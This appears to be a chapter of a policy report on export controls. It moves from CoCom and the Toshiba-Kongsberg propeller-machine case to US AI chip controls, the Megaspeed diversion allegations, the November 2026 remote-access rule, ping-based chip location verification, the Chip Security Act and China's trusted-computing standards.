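CoCom had no penalties for members that ignored its rules. Each government decided which of its sales to submit to the committee, so members could veto only the sales that others submitted. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because France was already selling similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom rejected the request, although France had never sought approval for its own sales and would not admit to them.

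### Suppliers outside CoCom

Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were neutral and never joined CoCom. They made some of the goods it controlled, and dealers also routed goods from member states through these countries.

The United States used its own law to put pressure on outsiders. A foreign company needed permission from the US Commerce Department to resell controlled American goods to another country. The rule could also apply to foreign products with American parts, so a Swedish firm that built American chips into its telephone exchanges might need permission to sell one to Poland. No other CoCom member had re-export controls like these, and Wrubel reports that some Europeans called them technological imperialism.

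Washington also offered rewards. At first the reward was aid, which a 1951 law denied to any country that let strategic goods go to the communist bloc. Later, when Europe no longer needed aid, Congress allowed neutral countries that adopted similar controls to receive the same easier access to American technology as CoCom members. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland all tightened their rules during the 1980s.

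This was a non-party trade restriction combined with a side payment, and it worked on countries that needed American parts. Current US controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines extend abroad in much the same way. But the re-export rules did not apply to a machine made entirely from Japanese and Norwegian parts.

### Nine axes described as two

A ship's propeller blade is a twisted curve, and small errors in its shape make the propeller noisier. To cut the blade accurately, a milling machine has to move and turn its tool in several directions, or axes, at once. A computer called a numerical controller directs the movement. In the early 1980s, CoCom's rules allowed the Soviet bloc to buy controllers that could move two axes at once, or three with special permission.

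The Soviet trade agency Tekmashimport wanted something much better, and in 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ) it approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki found a supplier in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. According to Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a history published by the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn attention from Japanese export officials. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual agent, therefore handled the export.

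The Soviet buyers asked for controllers from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. In 1981, both manufacturers signed contracts to supply equipment they knew they could not legally export. A second order for Toshiba machines followed. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) is the source for most of the details below.

| What the Soviet Union received | Seller | Approximate price | Description given to officials |
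|---|---|---|---|
| Four milling machines that moved nine axes at once | Toshiba Machine | $17 million | A simpler two-axis model for an electric power utility |
| Controllers and software for those machines | Kongsberg | $2 million | A two-axis controller for civilian use |
| Four five-axis milling machines | Toshiba Machine | $11 million | Drilling machines |

Neither government noticed. The Japanese application named a model that did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, but nobody at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) queried it. Customs officers in both countries could check the papers but lacked the means to check the machines. The sellers shipped the equipment directly to Leningrad, without routing it through a neutral country, and their own engineers installed it at the Baltic shipyard.

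Kongsberg's part in the sale is especially relevant to a hardware mandate. Its paperwork listed the NC2000, a controller designed for Eastern Europe with its abilities limited to satisfy CoCom, but the company delivered a controller without the limit. An inspector could have caught the deception by switching on the controller and telling it to move a third axis. A GPU with a disabled proof checker could go through customs just as easily, which is another reason to test sample chips.

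### A letter to Paris

In December 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had represented Wako Koeki in Moscow, described the sale in a letter to CoCom. The firm had dismissed him, and Japanese officials said that he had first asked for money to keep quiet. Some Pentagon officials said instead that they had worked out what had happened from a series of clues. In neither account did the licensing offices detect the sale.

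Japan was slow to act on the letter. American officials flew to Tokyo a year later to press the case, and told Norway about Kongsberg's role in January 1987. The Norwegians were sceptical, because earlier American accusations against their companies had proved wrong. According to a timeline in the US Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), Norway's chief prosecutor ordered an investigation on 27 February, and Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine's offices on 30 April.

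The Norwegian police found that the problem went back much further. Of 141 Kongsberg controllers that reached the Soviet Union from 1974 onwards, 112 were exported in breach of CoCom's rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, most had gone first to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own machines and re-exported them. Wicken considers only 17 of the sales serious breaches. Most of the others took place before members had settled how the rules applied to computerised controllers, or involved three-axis models that Norway would probably have licensed if Kongsberg had asked.

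The courts did little to punish the offenders. Breaking CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime in Norway, so prosecutors charged a Kongsberg sales manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. A two-year time limit on export offences stopped them from charging others that June. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, roughly $16,000, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences of a year or less.

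Government orders and public embarrassment hurt the companies far more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, a penalty that King's College London values at more than $100 million. It also stopped C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although the parent company said it had known nothing about the sale. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary.

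Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate voted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group and from Kongsberg for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that the ban would make allies less willing to cooperate and might provoke retaliation. American companies that depended on Toshiba lobbied against it, including Apple, which bought a printer from Toshiba.

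The law that Congress passed in August 1988 was much narrower. It banned imports from only the two subsidiaries, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, for three years. It also barred the parent companies from selling to the US government for that period, with some exceptions. The threat had become less credible as its cost to Americans became clear, which is what Barrett's work on treaty enforcement would predict.

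### What Soviet submarines gained

Navies at the time found submarines mainly by listening for them. A fast-turning propeller creates bubbles that collapse noisily, and its blades also make noise as they cut through the disturbed water behind the hull. Critics of the sale claimed that better propellers had made Soviet submarines 20 times quieter. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO had once been able to hear one from 200 miles away but could now hear it only from 10.

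Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. One Pentagon official said regaining the American advantage would cost $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years, roughly a thousand times what the Soviet Union had paid for the equipment. Another estimate put the cost of modifying detection equipment at more than $10 billion. These were estimates of what it might cost to restore the American lead, but the sale was responsible for only part of the Soviet progress.

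Soviet submarines had been getting quieter long before the machines arrived. Wicken cites a Norwegian defence research estimate that their noise had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years and require no breakthrough. The first two nine-axis machines were in place by the end of 1983. The Oscar and the Typhoon, two of the new submarine types that Norway's defence chief described as quieter, had appeared by then.

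The propeller is also only one source of noise. Pumps and other machinery on a nuclear submarine may be louder, and by the mid-1980s Soviet designers had improved both the machinery and the hulls. US Navy officials credited much of the improvement to Soviet engineering. They also blamed a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, which had told Moscow how well the Americans could track its submarines.

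In the mid-1970s, before the Toshiba machines arrived, the Baltic shipyard received five-axis French milling machines with Kongsberg controllers, which it used to make propellers. France had not asked CoCom for approval because it disagreed with American and British officials about whether the rules covered the machines. Some American officials later concluded that Toshiba's five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, and that the better-known nine-axis machines had made propellers for aircraft carriers.

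The milling machines probably helped make Soviet submarines quieter, mainly by increasing production of quiet propellers. Norwegian and American experts thought Soviet workers could already make these propellers by finishing them by hand, as American workers still did. But that was slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. Automatic milling let it fit good propellers to more of them sooner. American officials also described a submarine that had entered port noisy and left much quieter, although a refit could have changed its machinery as well.

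The affair was also useful to the Pentagon's export-control office, which was fighting a bill in Congress that would have loosened controls on sales to allies. The office used the case to argue that those allies could not be trusted with American technology. The Navy had reason to want more money for submarine detection, but it had spent or budgeted about $15 billion on new methods between 1983 and 1987, much of it before the affair became public. Toshiba and Kongsberg were therefore not responsible for the whole cost of better detection.

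### Whether CoCom slowed Soviet technology

CoCom's supporters expected it only to delay the spread of technology. The Bucy report, an influential Pentagon study from 1976, said that controls should preserve "lead time", the number of years the West was ahead. It recommended concentrating on manufacturing knowledge and equipment, because a finished product was less useful to a buyer who could not make more. By that standard, the sale of a propeller-milling machine was a serious breach, since one machine can make propellers for decades.

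The Soviet Union obtained a lot of Western technology. According to a press report that Wrubel cites, it had illegally acquired 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s. American inspectors uncovered 2,851 attempted illegal exports in a little over two years in the early 1980s. Richard Perle, who led the Pentagon's campaign for stricter controls, said that the Soviet Union had built its microelectronics industry almost entirely with Western knowledge and equipment. He was arguing for tighter rules, but his statement is also evidence of how much the existing rules had let through.

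Even so, the Soviet Union did not catch up in computing. Its engineers copied IBM's 360 series mainframes, which went on sale in the mid-1960s, but produced their own versions only in the early 1970s, when IBM had already moved on to newer machines. A US National Academies panel judged in 1987 that Soviet technology still lagged the West by several years in most militarily important areas. The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that the Soviet strategy of copying Western chips kept the country's chip industry permanently behind.

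CoCom's controls were not the only cause of that lag. Soviet factories had trouble making chips reliably even when they had the designs, and central planning gave managers little reason to try anything new. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* argues that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory, but nobody can test this against a Soviet economy that had unrestricted access to Western equipment. Controls probably had the most effect in fields that changed quickly, such as chips, where a factory needs new tools every few years. They had less effect where a single purchase was enough, or where Soviet engineers were already strong, as they were in high-strength submarine hulls.

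Controls were costly for the West too. The same National Academies panel estimated that they cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985 in administration and lost sales. Germany and Japan also had losses, and they had more reason than the United States to resent them because they traded more with the East.

The value of delay under a hardware mandate would depend on how adopting states used the time. A few years without unguarded GPUs might let them prepare better defences. The same delay would help less with DNA synthesizers if there was still no defence when the first unguarded machine arrived.

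### Why the leak came from members

American officials had worried about the neutral countries for years, but the propeller machines came from companies in two allied countries. Although both governments had promised to stop such sales, neither they nor the companies had a strong enough reason to take that promise seriously.

Kongsberg's computer division had lost money in almost every year of its existence and was close to collapse when it took the order. Norwegian security police had warned that Soviet buyers looked for firms in financial trouble. Many of the division's engineers probably saw CoCom's rules as a way for the United States to hamper foreign competitors, a common view in the European computer industry. The division's salespeople had also spent years getting to know their Soviet customers, and a controller that complied with the rules would not have won the contract.

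The governments also had weak incentives to enforce the controls. In Japan, MITI licensed exports but also promoted Japanese industry. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. The United States was a much larger country with more to license, but the gap also reflected how much each government cared about the controls. If a sale made Soviet submarines harder to find, the US Navy bore most of the cost, while the seller's country got the order and the jobs.

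This is free-riding by members. In the threshold model, a state that joins also adopts the mandate, but real governments can keep their access to members' technology while spending very little on enforcement. A trade ban on outsiders does not affect these governments, just as it did not affect China's foam factories. The penalty has to depend on how well a member enforces the mandate, which is much harder to measure than membership.

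### Stronger enforcement and a weaker successor

Japan and Norway quickly reformed their export controls once the United States made the issue important to them. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export offences from three years to five, let officials suspend a violator's trade for up to three years, and greatly increased its licensing staff. It also set up a council to examine exports of the most sensitive goods every week. Norway proposed a law with sentences of up to five years and a ten-year time limit for prosecutions. The law would also cover services and technical knowledge, and the government planned random checks of companies' internal procedures.

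The affair interrupted a move towards lighter controls. American reformers had been gaining ground in Congress, and the Multinational Monitor (1987) wrote that the disclosure had "taken the wind out of their sails". *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* reported that CoCom's members agreed in January 1988 to enforce the rules more strictly while shortening the list. They planned to lift controls on less powerful personal computers, such as Apple's IIGS, and keep them on stronger ones. The shorter list made sense because a licensing office that has to examine every cheap computer has less time for a two-storey milling machine. A mandate that required proofs from every small drone could similarly overload its inspectors.

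CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union broke up, and its members closed it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and now has 42 participating states, including Russia. They agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each state decides which sales to license. A state that refuses a sensitive sale informs the others. Another state may still make the sale, but for some goods it has to report doing so.

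No participant can therefore veto another's export. Adding a technology to the lists still requires consensus, so if other members want to keep a new technology from Russia, Russia can block its listing. Members can then control that technology only through national laws or by agreement among a smaller group.

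## AI chip export controls: diversion, rented computing and location checks

With Russia able to block new entries on the Wassenaar lists, the United States has relied mostly on its own law to keep advanced AI chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, first imposed controls on these chips in October 2022. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. That includes most leading AI chips, because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, has them made in Taiwan.

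The controls are much less ambitious than a proof-checking mandate because they restrict who may have the chips, not what the chips may compute. They still show how far one government can control GPUs in countries that have not adopted its rules.

### Where the chips go and who owns the buyer

At first, exporters mainly had to consider where the chips were going. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls, and exporters also had to consider who the buyer was. A company headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever it took delivery.

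In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the current rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

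The United States has loosened controls on some older chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review sales of Nvidia H200-class chips to China case by case, where they previously presumed refusal. The policy caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences. Its newer and faster Blackwell chips remain off limits.

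A buyer can get around these rules by hiding who owns it or where the chips are going. American officials suspect that a company called Megaspeed did both.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) describes how it became a large buyer, drawing on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the rules changed, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

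Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience of running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, which would buy very little AI hardware. But the Chinese technology company Alibaba agreed to be its main customer, lenders supplied billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent billions on Nvidia chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because the buyer was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

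In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026), the sponsors of a chip-tracking bill say Megaspeed imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. They also call the company a spin-off of a cloud firm owned by the Chinese government. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, though $12 billion of chips may not have been delivered.

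In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia barred the company from further purchases. Nvidia says it did this voluntarily. The government had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its public list of foreign firms that need a licence to buy American goods. It also had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular customer.

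Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips, because other companies that bought from Nvidia could still supply it. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, which had been a primary supplier. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US export controls do not prohibit selling AI chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them without a licence.

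Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell the servers to data centres. A chipmaker's private blocklist has little effect if the firms further down the supply chain don't use it. A maker of proof-checking GPUs would have the same trouble enforcing rules about who could receive them.

### What Jensen Huang's testimony left open

House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed in an 11-hour interview on 1 December 2026. He had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In a prepared statement, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, he had agreed by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there.

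The committee's Republicans reported that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

Two days later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia later learned Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. That may be partly why Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Huang still did not say how many chips were involved.

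His admission that smuggling happens is not an admission that Megaspeed did it, and several claims about the company are easy to run together.

| Claim | Standing on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Huang accepts this, and US prosecutors have charged several groups |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | An allegation under investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
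| Megaspeed was a Chinese company with a Singapore front | An allegation that the reported timing and finances support but do not prove |
| Nvidia knowingly sold to a company that was diverting chips | Huang denies it, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia |

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports the Justice Department's comment. Many of the chips may also have stayed in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rented them. If so, a search for smuggled shipments would not detect this use.

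### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 for 2024 from a forthcoming report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That estimate came from a model whose results ranged from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, uses an estimate of 140,000 for the same year in *The Chip Security Act*. It values those chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each.

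That price allows a rough check against other evidence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. At the same price, that would be 20,000 to 28,000 chips, or 80,000 to 112,000 a year if the pace held. The period is different and one quarter may not be typical, but the result is close to the central estimates and far below a million.

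Megaspeed's reported $4.6 billion of imports would buy roughly 90,000 to 130,000 chips at that price, though the real number may be lower because newer chips cost more and the imports may have included other equipment. This one company's purchases were about as large as the best estimate of a whole year's smuggling. The established figures may be too low if most of those chips went to China, but they may need no correction if the chips stayed in data centres elsewhere.

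A count is also a poor measure of how much the chips matter to the buyer. Erich Grunewald, who studies the control of computing power at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has estimated that smuggled chips provided between a tenth and a half of China's capacity to train AI models. The low estimate would mean that the controls let some chips through but are still very restrictive, while the high one would mean that half of China's training capacity comes from chips they failed to stop.

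Court cases give a lower bound on chip smuggling and show how it works. The letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office lists one ring that bought chips through front companies and removed Nvidia's labels, and another that sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Singapore raided more than 20 places and charged three people over false papers for chips supposedly bound for Malaysia. In the largest case, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. They allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels from the real servers, then put the labels on dummy servers for auditors to inspect.

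The dummy servers are the closest parallel here to the false papers of the diamond trade. An auditor who counted labels would have found nothing missing, but having each machine cryptographically sign a random number would have exposed the fraud if the dummies had no working chips.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Export law traditionally controls the movement of goods, but renting a chip does not move it. If a Chinese company rents several thousand GPUs that arrived legally in a Malaysian data centre, a location check would not detect the rental, because every chip would still be at its declared location.

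Remote access therefore needed its own rule. Stronger action against smuggling would even have made renting more attractive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as aligning protections on remote use with those on physical shipments. (A 2026 presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.) John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

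It is less clear whether the rentals were already illegal. Morrison Foerster says that some statements in the new rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable. Megaspeed might therefore have served Alibaba lawfully from Southeast Asia, even if sending Alibaba the chips was illegal.

### The November 2026 rule

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, before any public comment, which remains open until 19 January 2027. It makes three main changes:

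- **Remote use.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
- **Five more countries.** Sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter files reports.
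- **Foreign chip factories.** A factory that makes advanced chips for an outside designer has to presume that they are restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent is based in a country that would need a licence to buy AI chips.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Data centres linked to work as one are counted together. A Chinese company might still stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, but training one large model across them would be slow and awkward.

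The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre operator buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt.

The factory checks address a different loophole. A Chinese company that cannot buy a good AI chip could design one and order it through a front company from TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the rule with restoring existing restrictions on such orders that the government had not fully enforced.

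Under the new rule, Megaspeed's suppliers would need a licence to ship to Singapore regardless of who owned Megaspeed on paper, and a shipment from Aivres would need one too. The rule on remote use is harder to enforce because it depends on what the exporter knows. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers, but Megaspeed's history suggests that a company with billions of dollars to gain may not do so thoroughly.

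BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export system. In the threshold model, this threat raises t, what a country loses by staying out. The threat is effective while data centres in these countries want Nvidia chips, but it would be much less effective if they could buy equally good chips from China.

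The rule placed no controls on trained AI models. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the new rule was enough, saying on his return from Asia that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Congress has continued to work on three bills that go further, one of which would have American chips report their location.

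### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification checks that a chip is at the location specified in its export approval. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls. The leading alternative, ping-based verification, times the same kind of signed reply that can prove a GPU's identity. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and checks that the chip signed its reply with its secret key. The landmark then calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered during the round trip.

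The random number stops someone from preparing the answer in advance. If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d from the landmark must satisfy

d ≤ v × t / 2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The message has to travel from the landmark to the chip and back, so a reply that takes 1 millisecond puts the chip within 200 × 1 / 2 = 100 km of the landmark. Radio travels through air about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km.

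Suppose a chip approved for Singapore is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Its reply to a Singapore landmark would take at least 26 milliseconds, even through a straight fibre. The smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip look further away, but can't get below that minimum, because it is set by the speed of light in fibre. A chip that deliberately answered every landmark slowly might appear to be anywhere on Earth, which would look suspicious.

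Replies can also be late when nobody is cheating, because cables take indirect routes and computers need time to process messages. A 5-millisecond reply only proves that the chip is within 500 km of the landmark, an area that might include two countries near a border. Using more landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap. The CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km).

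The cost of location checks looks small compared with a smuggling trade worth billions. Transformer reports estimates of less than $1 million for the software update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 new servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Rented servers might be cheaper, and a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips has already used Google's servers.

### What location checks can't do

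The method depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone extracts it, another machine closer to the landmark could answer instead. This would take highly specialised tools, but a government might have them. Chips in facilities with no outside network connection can't answer at all, so somebody has to inspect them.

A failed location check gives investigators a lead but doesn't recover the chip, and BIS has few people to follow leads in other countries. Even a successful check doesn't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't protect against renting.

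Location checks would help a hardware mandate most by stopping certified GPUs from being moved to places where their owners could take them apart unobserved. They would not help with GPUs that a non-adopting state built for itself, because the state would have no reason to make those GPUs respond to the checks.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House a few days later. The original bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law.

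The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a ping check, a periodic audit at the buyer's site or one of a few other methods. The department would also have to require reports when a check fails or somebody tampers with a chip.

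The deadlines also became longer. Commerce would have a year to introduce the first mechanisms, two years to study stronger ones, and up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026 on these terms, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and the stronger ones until the end of 2030, by which time a generation of AI chips could be obsolete.

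Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, supports the bill but points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections. An owner who knows the date can move hardware before the auditors arrive, so a scheduled audit might satisfy the law but catch only careless smugglers. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case lend weight to the objection.

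### Industry objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

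Nvidia had already said publicly that software to report a chip's location was technically feasible. It now has a product, Fleet Intelligence, that Huang says can help detect smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the product. The claim that location checks may be impossible now looks weak, though trade groups can still reasonably argue that nobody has tested them across millions of chips.

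Other critics compare the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s device with a built-in way for the US government to read encrypted messages. Supporters reply that a ping reveals a chip's rough location but nothing about what it is being used for. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about apparent diversion or tampering. The industry is also concerned about sites without network connections, for which the bill allows audits or certification by an American company that controls the chips.

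The bill also says that nobody may read it as requiring a kill switch or anything else that could hinder a chip's operation, so a smuggled GPU would still run normally in Shenzhen. This reassures customers, but a proof-checking mandate would have to go much further, because a proof-checking GPU must be able to refuse a job. A government that wanted such GPUs would have to defend a feature that this bill's supporters promise the bill doesn't contain.

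The commercial objection, which is harder to answer, is that foreign buyers may distrust any chip that reports to an American company and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. China has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. But the CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking would let the United States approve sales it would otherwise have to refuse. Both effects are plausible. American chipmakers probably lose few sales because of tracking while their chips are clearly better, but they could lose many more if that lead disappeared.

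### Three bills in the defence package

Lawmakers want to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The push began in July 2026, when Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

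The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, so an administration could not license them. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which would put part of the November rule's purpose into law.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it would ban selling China any of the immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. These machines use ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. The bill would also restrict equipment from Japan's Tokyo Electron and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened one part, so companies would need American permission to service restricted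 machines already in China instead of being banned outright from doing so.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the bills' backers needed to attach them to the package. As of 5 December, none of the three bills was law. The Council on Foreign Relations expects all three to pass by the end of the year, but the final wording could still differ from the committee texts.

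The MATCH Act would revive a dispute from CoCom, the Cold War export control group, over who pays for American security policy. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. The Dutch government would have 150 days to restrict those sales itself, though it values the security benefit less than the US government does.

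## China's own security standards and chip supply

American chip controls most affect countries that can't make good AI chips themselves. China is trying to develop that ability, and its government has promoted Chinese standards for security hardware for more than twenty years. If other countries adopted a proof-checking mandate, China could stay outside it and use its own unguarded GPUs, or certify devices against its own rule.

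### How a computer reports what it is running

Trusted computing is a set of techniques that rely on a small protected chip to show that a computer started with the intended software. Huawei's *Trusted Boot* describes a process in which a small fixed program runs first and measures the next piece of software by calculating its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software at all. That piece then measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.

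Each measurement m goes into a register inside the protected chip. Software can't simply write a new value there. The chip combines the measurement with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, m).

The final value depends on every measurement and their order, so a malicious program that starts late in the chain can't erase the record that it was loaded. When a remote customer asks for a report, the chip signs the final value with a secret key. The customer then compares that value with the one the approved software would produce.

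The report shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. A proof-checking GPU would still need a similar report, because without one a customer or inspector could not tell whether the owner had replaced the approved checker with one that accepts everything.

### Which chip starts first

The international version of the protected chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), specified by an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group. It is a root of trust, meaning a component that the rest of the system must trust without verifying it. In an ordinary computer, the TPM depends on the main processor to send it measurements. If the first program the processor runs sends false measurements, the TPM will sign them.

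China has two security standards of its own. The Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) does roughly the same job as the TPM but uses Chinese cryptographic algorithms, and the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) controls the machine's startup.

| | TPM | TCM | TPCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Stores keys and measurements, signs reports | Stores keys and supplies the cryptography | Measures the first software and controls start-up |
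| Usual algorithms | RSA, AES, SHA-2 | SM2, SM3, SM4 | Those of the TCM |
| When it acts | When the processor sends it something | When another component calls on it | Before the processor runs |

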